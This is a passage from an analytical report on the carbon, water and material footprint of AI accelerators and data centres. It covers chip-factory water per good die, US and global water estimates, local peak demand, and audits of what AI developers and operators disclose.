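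The rising trend in carbon has better support, since Nvidia's own figures and those of Lees-Perasso and colleagues both increase from one generation to the next. But sources with similar totals can still disagree about how much each part contributes. For one H100, the three sources compare as follows.

| Part of an H100 (kg CO₂e) | Morand and colleagues' model | Lees-Perasso and colleagues | Nvidia |
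|---|---|---|---|
| Main chip | 16 | 122 | 42 |
| Memory | 147 | 81 | 68 |
| Everything else | 33 | 33 | 54 |
| Total | 197 | 235 | 164 |

The totals differ by a factor of 1.4, but the figures for the main chip differ by a factor of almost eight. Morand and colleagues took their value per square centimetre from Intel processors made in 2016 and 2017 with an older process, which probably makes their chip estimate too low. They also held memory density constant, which probably makes their memory estimate too high. The two errors partly cancel for this card but would not for a card with a different balance of chip and memory. Nvidia's main-chip row also includes networking chips, so the boundaries differ slightly.

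### Water in chip factories

Chip factories rinse each silicon wafer many times as they build up its layers. The rinsing requires ultrapure water, which contains almost no minerals, particles or microbes, because a speck left on a wafer can ruin a circuit. The factories also use water in cooling towers and in equipment that cleans exhaust gases, and the power stations that supply their electricity use water too.

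Most rinsing water stays liquid, so a factory can treat it and reuse it or send it to a sewer. Consumption comes mainly from evaporation in the cooling towers. Suppose a factory's processes use 10 million litres a day, of which 1 million evaporate. Without recycling, it withdraws 10 million litres and discharges 9 million. If it recycles 7 million, it withdraws 3 million and discharges 2 million, but it still consumes 1 million. A recycling rate is therefore useful for judging a factory's demand on the local supply, but very little use for judging its consumption. The rate matters most in places such as Taiwan, where Falk and colleagues note that chip factories have faced repeated droughts.

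To estimate the water used per chip, the analyst first divides the factory's water use by the number of wafers, ideally adjusting for the extra steps that advanced wafers go through. The analyst then divides the water per wafer by the number of working chips, or good dies, on each wafer, which makes a large difference for big accelerators.

A standard wafer is 30 centimetres across and has an area of 707 square centimetres. Dividing that by an H100 chip's 8.14 gives 87, but only about 63 whole rectangles of that size fit on a circle. Some of those will have defects. Lees-Perasso and colleagues estimate the losses with Murphy's formula and an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre. If A is the chip's area and D the defect density, then

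Share that work = [(1 − e^(−A×D)) ÷ (A×D)]² = 0.47

If 47% of the dies on a wafer work, it yields about 30 good dies. If processing the wafer consumed 6,000 litres of water, each good die would account for 200 litres, whereas dividing the water by area alone would give 69 litres per die. The real share of usable dies may be higher than 47%, since manufacturers can sometimes switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the chip, but they do not publish that share.

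High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the main chip, is harder to assess because each block is a stack of thin chips. The A100's six blocks cover about 5 square centimetres, but the silicon inside them has several times that area. One bad layer can also spoil a finished stack and waste its good layers.

The French study is one of the few recent ones to compare the main chip with the memory. For the modelled H100, the main chip scores 42 cubic metres equivalent and the memory 31. For the GH200, which contains the same type of GPU and a similar amount of fast memory, the scores are 29 and 9. The study's estimates for similar memory therefore differ by a factor of more than three. The scores also combine the factory's own water use with that of the power stations that supply it, and converting them to litres requires the scarcity weights for each location.

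The 2025 OLMo study's estimate of about 100 litres of water per H100 leaves out the memory, which may well need a comparable amount. Including it would require each factory's water withdrawal, water consumption and number of good dies per wafer, for logic and memory separately. Nvidia's suppliers could calculate all of these.

### Spreading the impact over a working life

The table below shows how GPT-4's share of mineral depletion changes with the A100's assumed working life, using a manufacturing score of 0.00605 kg Sb eq and 57 million GPU-hours.

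| Card lifetime | Share of time in use | Working hours per card | Mineral depletion assigned to GPT-4 (kg Sb eq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 8,760 | 39 |
| 3 years | 60% | 15,768 | 22 |
| 3 years | 100% | 26,280 | 13 |
| 6 years | 60% | 31,536 | 11 |
| 10 years | 100% | 87,600 | 4 |

Changing the assumed life of a card from three years to ten cuts the result by 70%, but it doesn't reduce the amount of ore mined. Lees-Perasso and colleagues make this point about their own sensitivity tests. A longer life reduces the real impact only if operators buy fewer new cards as a result, and they often buy cards for speed rather than to replace broken ones.

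The assumed lifetime should also match how long the operator uses the hardware. If a company spreads the impact of its cards over ten years but scraps them after three, 70% of the impact is not assigned to any model. If it sells them after three years, the buyer can take on the remaining 70%, provided the seller has not already counted it. A register of purchase and retirement dates would prevent both unassigned impact and double counting.

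A chip's lifetime may depend on how heavily it is used. Falk and colleagues point out that constant heavy use spreads the impact over more work but also heats the chip, which can shorten its life. They lack the data to calculate the best balance.

Keeping cards longer reduces the metal used to make new ones but can increase water use. An A100 running at 400 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, and generating that electricity consumes about 11,000 litres of water at the US average. A new card that did the same work with half the electricity would save about 5,400 litres a year, but making it would add 0.006 to 0.009 kg Sb eq of metal depletion. An operator in a dry region with an inefficient fleet might reasonably replace its cards, while one concerned mainly with metals might keep them. Any calculation that compares the two options requires a judgement about how much water is worth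 how much metal.

### Disposal, recycling and electronic waste

Disposal contributes little to most of the A100's scores, although it accounts for about a third of the freshwater toxicity. Falk and colleagues think even this is too low, because the databases cover only legal treatment and much electronic waste goes to informal yards where workers burn it or strip it with acid. They excluded the end-of-life water figure, which was over 1,000 cubic metres equivalent per card and 17 times the manufacturing score, because of an error in the database. Anyone who copies the study's raw tables could easily include that figure by mistake.

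Life cycle assessments differ in which product they credit for recycling. Falk and colleagues give the A100 no credit for metal that recyclers may recover from it. The benefit goes instead to the product made from the recycled metal, since that product needs less mining. Other analysts reduce the original product's footprint by the mining that the recovered metal will avoid. If a recycler recovered 90% of the metals in the heatsink, this credit could cut the card's mineral score from about 0.0061 to 0.0015 kg Sb eq. Either rule can work, but using both would credit the same copper twice. For a new card, the no-credit rule has the advantage of not relying on an assumption about recycling years later.

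Projections of electronic waste multiply the number of servers by the mass of each, then use a server lifetime to estimate when that mass will be discarded. GreenIT.fr (2025) estimates that there are 1.13 million AI servers worldwide in 2025 and will be 7.63 million in 2030, each with eight GPUs. If each server weighed 123 kilograms, the listed maximum for Nvidia's DGX A100, the 2030 fleet would weigh about 940,000 tonnes.

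Dividing that by a three-year life gives 310,000 tonnes of waste a year, which is too high for 2030 because the servers retired that year were bought in 2027, when the fleet was much smaller. If the fleet grows steadily between the two dates, at about 46% a year, a three-year life gives roughly 170,000 tonnes of waste in 2030 and a six-year life about 40,000. Doubling the lifetime therefore cuts that year's waste by three-quarters rather than half, although much of the reduction is waste postponed to later years.

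The number of servers is uncertain too. Morand and colleagues criticise an estimate that the Shift Project, a French think tank, made by dividing the world's AI computing power by the speed of each year's most common card. This method overestimates the number of cards when a new generation becomes the most common. Any waste projection based on such a count would include the same error.

Tonnage is also a poor measure of harm. A heavy steel chassis sent to a scrap dealer may do less damage than a few kilograms of circuit boards burnt in the open. A useful waste figure would therefore separate equipment that operators resell, that licensed recyclers treat and that nobody can trace.

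## National totals and local water supplies

US federal agencies have never systematically assessed how much water the country's data centres use, and the US Geological Survey has not published a separate estimate for commercial water users since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). National totals therefore come from models, which start with an estimate of how many servers exist, as projections of electronic waste do.

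### How the US total is built

The most widely used model comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL). Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, combined market analysts' records of server shipments with assumed lifetimes to estimate how many servers were running each year. They then estimated the average power of each type, which depends on its utilisation, or how hard it works on average compared with its maximum:

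Average power = operating power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Suppose an AI server draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle, and its utilisation is 20%. Its average power is 3.2 kilowatts, so a million such servers use 28 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year. At a PUE of 1.145, LBNL's 2024 average for sites with AI equipment, the sites use 32 TWh in total.

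Estimating on-site water use from electricity use requires knowing how the buildings are cooled. Shehabi and colleagues simulated nine common cooling systems using weather data from 965 stations, and used market data and expert advice to estimate how common each system is. They estimated the water used at power stations from the mix of plants that supplies each area.

The 2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023. It estimated that the sites themselves consumed 66 billion litres of water (about 17 billion gallons) and that the power stations supplying them consumed nearly 800 billion litres (211 billion gallons), or 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour.

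The on-site figure is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. The simulations assume that cooling equipment runs as designed, which Shehabi and colleagues say is rarely the case. They also adjusted the results to fit the efficiency figures that companies report, so the model is not an independent check on those figures. The published averages also don't quite reproduce the on-site total. Dividing 176 TWh by the average PUE of 1.4 gives 126 TWh for computing, which would need 45 billion litres at the stated WUE of 0.36. Applying 0.36 to all 176 TWh gives 63 billion litres, which is closer to the published total, so the stated average may be per kilowatt-hour of total electricity. Applying the industry average WUE of 1.8 that Privette gives to the 126 TWh would put the on-site total at about 230 billion litres.

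For 2028 they projected that hyperscale data centres, the very large sites run by companies such as Google, would consume 60 to 124 billion litres on site. The upper end is 32.8 billion gallons, which a University of Colorado Boulder paper gives as the possible total for all US data centres. But that figure leaves out sites that rent space to other companies, and those sites also use a lot of water.

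Smith, Hubbard and colleagues updated LBNL's electricity estimates in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (June 2026). They estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 and expect them to use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. If power stations still consumed 4.52 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, generating 649 TWh would consume 2.9 trillion litres.

Bluefield Research, a market analysis firm, has a much lower estimate of 54 billion gallons (204 billion litres) at power stations in 2025, rising to 91 billion gallons in 2030, according to Water Finance & Management's *Which component of data centers presents the most risk for water?* Dividing the 2025 figure by LBNL's electricity estimate for that year gives about 0.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, a fifth of LBNL's factor, possibly because Bluefield left out evaporation from reservoirs. LBNL's highest electricity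 forecast for 2030 is only 1.6 times its lowest, so the water factor causes much more disagreement than the number of servers.

### How much of the total is AI

Analysts separate AI from other computing by its hardware. LBNL counts servers with accelerators as AI servers, plus some that have only ordinary processors but extra memory and networking. Servers with accelerators used more than 40 of the nearly 100 TWh consumed by all US servers in 2023. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of all data centre electricity by 2030. That share excludes the electricity for cooling them, which is counted separately in the model. Including it, at the PUE of 1.136 forecast for AI sites, raises the share to about 62%.

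The number of accelerators is uncertain. Forecasts of US shipments in 2030 fell by as much as half between editions of the market data. LBNL also assumes that every custom accelerator shipped worldwide goes to the United States, although Google rents out TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands. How heavily the servers are used matters more. The update assumes 20% utilisation for inference in 2030 and idle power at 20% of the rated maximum. Raising both to 30% raises the estimated electricity use of all US data centres by a fifth.

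Multiplying a national total for data-centre water use by AI's share of data-centre electricity gives only a rough estimate of AI's water use, because AI halls are often cooled differently. Shehabi and colleagues expected liquid-cooled AI servers to raise average on-site water use. It is also hard to tell from the hardware what it is used for, since accelerators rank adverts and recommend videos as well as run chatbots.

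### Global totals and an early forecast

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that global electricity demand from data centres grew 17% in 2025 and will double by 2030, while demand from AI-focused sites will triple. Enlit World gives the totals as 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030.

The UN University's water institute used almost the same forecast, 945 TWh, in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (UNU-INWEH, 2026). It expects data centres to consume 9.3 trillion litres of water in 2030, according to Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*. That is 9.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, twice the 4.9 that LBNL's figures for on-site and power-station water use give for the United States. Differences between national grids or a larger allowance for reservoir evaporation could explain some of the gap.

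The institute's press release, published in UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), compares this volume with the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa. This assumes about 20 litres per person per day, a very low allowance. The headline describes the whole volume as AI's water use, but the figure covers all data centres. The institute expects AI to use 40% of their electricity, and the same share of the water would be 3.7 trillion litres.

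Li and colleagues had earlier projected that AI alone would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water worldwide in 2027 and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. Only the consumption figures are comparable with the totals above, and they now look low. The UN institute estimates that AI used about a fifth of data centre electricity in 2025, or roughly 95 TWh, and will use about 380 TWh in 2030. Growth at a constant rate would bring AI's use to about 165 TWh in 2027. At 4.9 to 9.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, AI would then consume 0.8 to 1.6 billion cubic metres of water. But with a factor as low as Bluefield's, it would consume less than Li and colleagues forecast.

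| Estimate of water consumed | Covers | Year | Billion litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL, on site | US data centres | 2023 | 66 |
| LBNL, power stations | US data centres | 2023 | nearly 800 |
| Bluefield, power stations | US data centres | 2025 | 204 |
| Li and colleagues | AI worldwide | 2027 | 380–600 |
| UN University | Data centres worldwide | 2030 | 9,300 |

### Where "10.4 million acre-feet" came from

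In September 2026, Amir (2026) wrote in the TechRadar article *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* that those data centres "consume 10.4 million acre-feet of water". An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons. LBNL's 2023 total for all US data centres, including water used at power stations, is 0.7 million acre-feet. Amir's figure is about 15 times as large, yet it covers only about half the industry.

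The number comes from the Ceres analysis of power stations' water. In the summary reprinted in Maven's Notebook's *CERES REPORT* (2026), Ceres wrote that the data centres "depend on" 3.4 trillion gallons of freshwater a year. Bloomberg Law converted this to 10.4 million acre-feet and compared it with the 8 million that California's cities need each year. Its story, excerpted in Aquafornia's *Data centers use more water than California cities, study says* (2026), described the water as used. Two weeks later, TechRadar described it as consumed.

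Ceres's figure of 3.4 trillion gallons a year counted withdrawals, as Trellis reported, and it is too large to be consumption. It equals 9.3 billion gallons a day. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Freshwater use by US power plants* (2014) estimated that all the country's water-cooled power plants together consumed 2.8 to 5.9 billion gallons a day in 2008 and withdrew 60 to 170 billion. Evaporation from hydropower reservoirs could not make up the difference. Even at 18 gallons per kilowatt-hour, a high estimate cited by Argonne National Laboratory, 3.4 trillion gallons would take 189 TWh of hydroelectricity, almost as much electricity as all US data centres used in 2024.

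Power stations, not data centres, withdrew the 10.4 million acre-feet. At the US average ratio of consumption to withdrawal, they would have consumed about 0.7 million acre-feet and returned the rest. That matches LBNL's national total but still looks high for a figure that covers only half the country's data centres.

### What utility records show

Records from individual water systems are better evidence of strain on local supplies than any national total, but few are public. Water service agreements may limit what the utility or the data centre operator can disclose, and utilities usually report a data centre's use only as part of the total for their area.

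*The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), a presentation to Vermont legislators, lists some of the exceptions. In one city of about 70,000 people, a data centre is the largest water user, and its demand on the busiest day is about 6.5 times its daily average, a ratio called the peaking factor. For a Wisconsin site described as "zero-water", the peaking factor is about 30. In The Dalles, Google used 550 million gallons in 2025, an average of 1.5 million a day.

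Public water systems supply about 97% of the water that US data centres use on site, according to the Congressional Research Service. The local effect therefore depends on where the public system gets its water. Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, draws on Lake Michigan, while Phoenix and Mesa take a significant part of their supply from the Colorado River. A few operators supply themselves, and one planned site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, would pump groundwater for cooling.

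Most data centres send their wastewater to public treatment works. The Pacific Institute reports that a typical data centre consumes 74% of the water it withdraws, a much larger share than most commercial buildings do. So a town that recycles its wastewater would get back only about a quarter of the water it delivered to the site, and the minerals in it would be almost four times as concentrated.

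The type of cooling can affect a data centre's water use more than its size does. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives water use of 970 million gallons a year for a 150-megawatt data centre with water-cooled chillers and 69 million for one with dry coolers.

In Nevada, this choice could reverse the national pattern. The Desert Research Institute estimates that 12 planned projects there could consume between 5,021 and 37,343 acre-feet of water a year for cooling by 2033, plus 12,448 at power stations. On-site use would be between 0.4 and 3 times power-station use, whereas LBNL's national on-site total is a twelfth of its power-station total. Power-station use in the Nevada estimate works out at only 0.6 litres per kilowatt-hour. A Nevada official who relied on the national ratio could badly underestimate demand on local water systems.

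### Peak demand and annual volume

A utility has to size its treatment plant, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand, so a data centre's annual water volume is not enough to determine how much capacity it needs. Applying Ren's two peaking factors to a pair of imaginary sites shows how far annual volume and required capacity can diverge.

| | Site with cooling towers | "Zero-water" site |
|---|---|---|
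| Annual volume (gallons) | 100 million | 10 million |
| Average day (gallons) | 274,000 | 27,000 |
| Peaking factor | 6.5 | 30 |
| Busiest day (gallons) | 1.8 million | 0.8 million |

The second site uses a tenth as much water but needs nearly half as much capacity. An operator could truthfully advertise the site's low annual use while asking the town for much more capacity than that use suggests.

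*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* reports that a large data centre with evaporative cooling often needs more than a million gallons of water on a summer day, and that some planned sites may need as much as 8 million. Residents often use the most water on the same days. Comparisons with households usually hide these peaks because they use averages. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IEA equates the daily on-site water consumption of a 100-megawatt US data centre with that of 2,600 households. If the data centre had a peaking factor of 6.5, meaning that it used 6.5 times its daily average on its peak day, its use that day would match the average daily use of about 17,000 households.

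Annual volume still matters for a reservoir or aquifer that refills slowly, while peak demand matters for the size of the supply equipment. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* warns that the cost of enlarging that equipment can fall on residents rather than developers. An operator can fill a storage tank before hot weather to lower its peak demand, with little change in its annual volume.

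### Weighting water by scarcity

Neither measure accounts for how much water a place has. Life cycle assessments often adjust for this using factors from AWARE (Available Water Remaining). This method estimates how much water is left per square metre of a river basin after people and ecosystems have taken what they need. It then divides the world average by the basin's amount, so a basin with half the average gets a factor of 2. The factors range from 0.1 to 100.

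| Site | Water consumed (million litres) | Water remaining, compared with world average | AWARE factor | Weighted (million litres equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet basin | 400 | 2 times | 0.5 | 200 |
| Dry basin | 20 | One-fortieth | 40 | 800 |

The site in the dry basin consumes a twentieth as much water but scores four times as high. The weighted score is useful for comparing locations, provided the litres are published too, since readers cannot recover the 20 million from the 800 million without the factor. The weighting also applies one factor to a whole basin, so it cannot show that one town's wells are failing while the next town has a full reservoir.

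The main measure in the World Resources Institute's Aqueduct atlas is baseline water stress, which divides the water that all users in an area demand by the renewable supply. A ratio of 20% to 40% counts as medium-high, 40% to 80% as high and anything above that as extremely high. If users demand 39 billion litres in a basin with a supply of 100 billion, a data centre that needs 2 billion more moves the basin from medium-high to high. If the basin has the same supply but starts at 60%, its rating stays at high.

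A water-stress map describes the area rather than a data centre's effect on it. *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* (James, 2026) reports that two-thirds of 809 planned US projects are in places short of water. This is a good reason to examine those projects, but the figure counts a dry-cooled site the same as one that evaporates a million gallons a day. An estimate of the change in water stress is more informative. For example, Ceres found that data centre growth could raise water stress in Phoenix by as much as 32%, according to the trade news site Facilities Dive.

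### Small nationally, large in some towns

National totals support those who think the concern is overblown. ITIF calculates that data centres account for less than 1% of US water consumption, even with power stations included. The Congressional Research Service puts on-site use alone at about 2%, but this is hard to believe. If on-site use of 17 billion gallons were 2% of the total, the country would consume 850 billion gallons a year. According to figures in Latitude Media, Arizona alfalfa farmers alone use about 423 billion, and Americans put 3.2 trillion on their lawns.

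Other industries use more water too. A paper on the Nevada Legislature's website cites Bluefield's estimate that US data centres use 39 billion gallons a year, compared with 59 billion for chip factories, 533 billion for food and drink makers and 2,500 billion lost through leaking pipes. It also cites Virginia's legislative auditors, who found that 83% of data centres in the state use no more water than a large office building.

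But water is expensive to move, and *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* objects that data centres have no national reservoir to draw on. Water saved on a farm in Arizona does not help a town in Georgia whose treatment plant is at its limit. The Virginia finding also does not apply to the other 17% of data centres, which are the ones a water manager would worry about. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) accepts that the national share is small but still concludes that local use can be significant.

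The two positions are compatible, and the evidence supports both. A national percentage is a fair answer to the claim that AI is draining the country's water, but it is a poor basis for approving a particular site. To make that decision, a town needs to know the expected demand on the hottest day, the utility's spare capacity, and the state of the river or aquifer in a dry year.

The price of water is unlikely to limit how much data centers use. The Desert Research Institute puts the cost of cooling water for all 12 Nevada projects at no more than $4.1 million a year, which is trivial compared with the cost of the servers.

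Planning can also lag behind construction. *Data Centers in Texas* (2026), by the Greater Edwards Aquifer Alliance, an aquifer-protection campaign group, projects that the state's data centres could use 494,091 acre-feet a year by 2030. That is nine times LBNL's on-site total for the whole country in 2023, so it probably includes water used at power stations or assumes extraordinary growth. The group's point about timing doesn't depend on that number. Texas bases its State Water Plan on past use, so the new demand will not appear in it until at least 2032.

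## Audits of what companies disclose

Researchers have started to survey what AI developers and data centre operators publish about their environmental impact. These audits measure disclosure rather than water or material use, but they help explain why the estimates described so far need so many assumptions. A company can do well in one audit and badly in another, depending on what the auditors looked for.

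### Surveys of AI models

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, classified 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. They counted disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and as indirect if the developer released the model's weights, or enough about its training for outsiders to make an estimate. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models came with neither kind of disclosure.

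They also examined usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Among its 20 most used models in May 2025, those with no disclosure handled 84% of the tokens. The only one with direct disclosure, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, handled 2%. These figures don't represent all AI use, because OpenRouter's traffic excludes people who use the ChatGPT or Gemini apps.

Neither result is about water. A developer that reported only carbon was still counted as disclosing directly, even if it had estimated its carbon figure from the rated power of its chips.

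In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether they disclosed the energy, carbon, water and hardware for the final training run of their flagship model. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key environmental information. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed both energy and water use. The table's list of scored models comes from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and its per-request figures are those discussed earlier.

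| Developer | Model scored | Training energy and water | Water per request, published separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | Neither | 0.3 ml, "average" query |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Neither | None known |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Neither | 0.26 ml, median text prompt |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Neither | 45 ml, for Large 2 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Neither | None known |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Neither | None known |
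| Meta | Llama 4 | No water figure | None known |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Both | None known |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Both | None known |

The index gives Mistral no credit for its life cycle assessment, because the assessment covered Large 2 rather than Medium 3. It also gives Google no credit for its Gemini study, because the study measured prompts rather than training. DeepSeek scores nothing on energy, but Luccioni and colleagues put R1 under indirect disclosure because DeepSeek had published the GPU type and training length. The index is a year old, and several of these developers have since replaced the models it scored. It has no indicator for the hardware's materials or lifespan.

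*Hugging Carbon* (2026), a much larger survey, found a much lower disclosure rate. It covers more than two million repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and less than 0.2% of them disclose any environmental footprint. Many of the disclosed values were inconsistent or wrong. The percentage is a poor guide to how open the large developers are, because the site hosts many small variants of other people's models.

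### Surveys of data centre operators

The companies that own the data centres publish more. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) examined the latest environmental reports available in October 2025 from 11 large buyers of AI hardware. For each measure, it recorded whether the buyer gave a figure for the whole company, for all its data centres, for individual data centres and for AI alone.

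Seven of the 11 companies gave a company-wide figure for the water they consumed directly. Google and Meta also gave one for their data centres, and only Google gave one for each site. Only Meta reported the water used to generate its electricity. ByteDance and CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, published no environmental reports. None of the 11 companies gave any figure for AI.

Meta gets a "no" for site-level water because the study counted only consumption, but Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers* notes that Meta reports withdrawals for every municipality where it operates.

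The audit has also gone out of date quickly. Amazon published its first total for water in June 2026. A month later Microsoft published water and electricity figures by location, for the first time according to Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. The audit lists Microsoft's water consumption for the year to June 2024 as 5,807 million litres, but Microsoft now gives 6,693 million for the same year, 15% more.

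A 2026 survey, *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, covers the 20 largest operators. It has figures for both WUE and PUE for 13 of them. Some of the WUE figures count water withdrawal, some count water consumption, and for others the basis is unknown.

That ambiguity affects Amazon's claim to be seven times better than an industry average of 0.84 litres per kilowatt-hour. According to Latitude Media, the underlying data come from a study by a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, evidently de Vries-Gao. He calculated an average of 0.56 from the International Energy Agency's consumption figures. Amazon's *Water stewardship* page describes 0.84 as a withdrawal figure, so the company seems to have assumed that data centres withdraw 1.5 times what they consume. If they instead consume 80% of what they withdraw, as a cooling tower with good water does,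 the average would be 0.70 and Amazon would be about six times better.

The next table compares the four largest American operators. The entries on AI, equipment and the water used to generate electricity come mainly from de Vries-Gao's reading of the 2025 reports. A dash means the point is unclear.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Yes |
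| Total consumption | Yes | Yes | — | Yes |
| Figures by location | Water | Withdrawal and electricity, owned sites only | No | Withdrawal and electricity |
| Leased data centres | — | In the company total only | Apparently in the total | Separate line in site data |
| Electricity water | No | No | No | Yes |
| Water stress | Share of withdrawal by risk level | Share of withdrawal and consumption in stressed areas | — | Risk rating for each site |
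| AI separated from other services | No | No | No | No |
| Number of accelerators, or their materials | No | No | No | No |
| Retired hardware | Waste diversion rate | Server reuse and recycling rate | — | — |

Two companies with a "yes" in the same row may differ in how well their numbers have been checked. Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's company-wide water totals, but only to the level of "limited assurance", which involves far less testing than a full examination. Deloitte did not review the table of locations, the part a town would use.

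### What the gaps prevent

Without figures for AI alone, outsiders have to apply a company-wide average to it. de Vries-Gao estimated that AI systems worldwide would consume 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres of water in 2025, including the water used to generate their electricity. The calculation multiplies an estimate of AI's power demand by about 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. The low figure uses the demand at the end of 2024, 9.4 gigawatts, and the high one uses the 23 gigawatts that AI might reach by the end of 2025. Since neither level would have applied all year, a more natural central figure is about 540 billion litres, which assumes steady growth between them.

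The published range reflects only the uncertainty about power, so the true range must be wider. The water intensity of the grids that supply known US sites of Apple, Google and Meta runs from 0.68 to 11.98 litres per kilowatt-hour, and nobody outside the companies knows which of those sites hold the AI servers.

Google publishes water use for each site but not electricity use, so de Vries-Gao estimated electricity from water, assuming that every site uses 1.04 litres per kilowatt-hour used for computing. For the site in Storey County, Nevada, the estimate is 799,000 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run about nine AI servers rated at 10 kilowatts each. Either the site was barely operating or it needs hardly any water for cooling.

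Microsoft's new table lists both water and electricity use, so it can be used to test this method. Applying Microsoft's average ratio of water to electricity to the water used in Dublin gives about 60 million kilowatt-hours, but the actual figure is 1,309 million. In Phoenix it gives about 3,300 million, against an actual 954 million. The method is therefore close to useless for a single site, though the errors may partly cancel in a national total. De Vries-Gao calculated emissions of 7.2 million tonnes for Google's US sites, close to the 6.9 million Google reported for North America.

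Disclosures can also miss leased capacity. Microsoft's location table covers only data centres it owns, so if the company met all its growth by leasing, the table would show no increase even as water use rose in the towns with the leased data centres. The gap is worse when the landlord publishes nothing. The water used to train a model on servers rented from CoreWeave, for example, might not appear in any company's figures unless the customer chose to report it.

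Companies disclose almost nothing about materials. Axios reports that Google's greenhouse gas emissions rose 18% in 2025, largely because of manufacturing AI hardware, and Microsoft's emissions from capital goods, which include servers, rose 44% in a year to 9.0 million tonnes. Both companies are evidently buying a lot of equipment, but readers can't convert tonnes of carbon dioxide into a number of accelerators or kilograms of copper. Microsoft must hold some of the missing data, since it bases part of its carbon figure on life cycle assessments of its servers' materials and design.

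The figures for retired equipment are percentages, which don't show how many machines were disposed of. Microsoft reused or recycled 90.9% of its servers in the year to June 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Environmental Sustainability Report 2025 Reveals Tech Giants Achievments in Clean Energy*. That rate also combines reuse with recycling, although a server that someone else runs for three more years avoids far more mining than one that is recycled. Without purchase and retirement dates, nobody can check whether servers last the three to six years that life cycle assessments assume.

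### Water replenishment

All four operators count "replenishment" against their water use. They pay for projects such as restoring wetlands, recharging aquifers or helping farms irrigate with less water, and claim credit for the volume. Meta's *2024 volumetric water benefits* explains that Meta takes credit in proportion to its share of the cost when a project has several funders, and that it can count the benefit for several years if someone maintains the project.

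These volumes are harder to establish than a meter reading, because the benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. They also don't always represent extra water, since Microsoft's definition includes projects that improve water quality.

The companies also use different denominators to calculate the share of water they replenish. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) gives replenishment as 7.7 billion gallons (29 billion litres), or 78% of its freshwater consumption. That implies freshwater consumption of 9.9 billion gallons. Axios reports total consumption a billion gallons higher, presumably because some of Google's water is not fresh, and replenishment is 71% of that total. Microsoft divides by withdrawal, which is a stricter test because withdrawal is larger than consumption.

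Amazon's figures are hard to reconcile. According to Latitude Media, the company announced in June that it had returned two-thirds of the water its data centres used in 2025. Its sustainability report puts progress towards returning more water than it uses at 75%. A summary from AWS, its cloud division, gives 9.4 billion litres returned from projects active at the end of 2025, almost exactly the amount withdrawn. The last figure may be an annual rate that the projects reached only by December.

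Location matters more than any of this. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) reports that Microsoft returned more water than it withdrew worldwide for the first time, but that the larger objective is to replenish the same watersheds it draws from. The location table gives an idea of how far the company is from that objective.

| Location | Withdrawn (million litres) | Replenished (million litres) |
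|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 981 | 2,675 |
| Querétaro, Mexico | 19 | 1,119 |
| San Antonio, Texas | 420 | 922 |
| Quincy, Washington | 1,292 | 833 |
| Singapore | 423 | None |
| Boydton, Virginia | 362 | None yet |
| All 29 locations | 4,717 | 6,247 |

Across the 29 locations, replenishment equals 132% of withdrawal. But a surplus in Querétaro doesn't replenish water in Boydton, and if each location's replenishment is counted only up to the amount withdrawn there, the share falls to 52%. Some of the surplus may be meant to cover nearby leased sites, whose water the table omits. Microsoft also argues, reasonably, that not every place needs extra water. Singapore's data centres, for example, run almost entirely on recycled or otherwise non-potable water. Still, the worldwide and local results are very different, and readers need the table of locations to see the difference.

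Meta has the most demanding local target. *Our approach to water restoration* (2026) commits Meta to restoring 200% of the water it consumes in regions of high water stress and 100% in regions of medium stress. However, the target covers only water consumed in operations that Meta owns. In 2024 the company consumed 3.1 billion litres directly and reported another 72.2 billion for its electricity, so a "water positive" claim would cover at most 4% of the water consumption it reports.

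### Figures released late, or withdrawn

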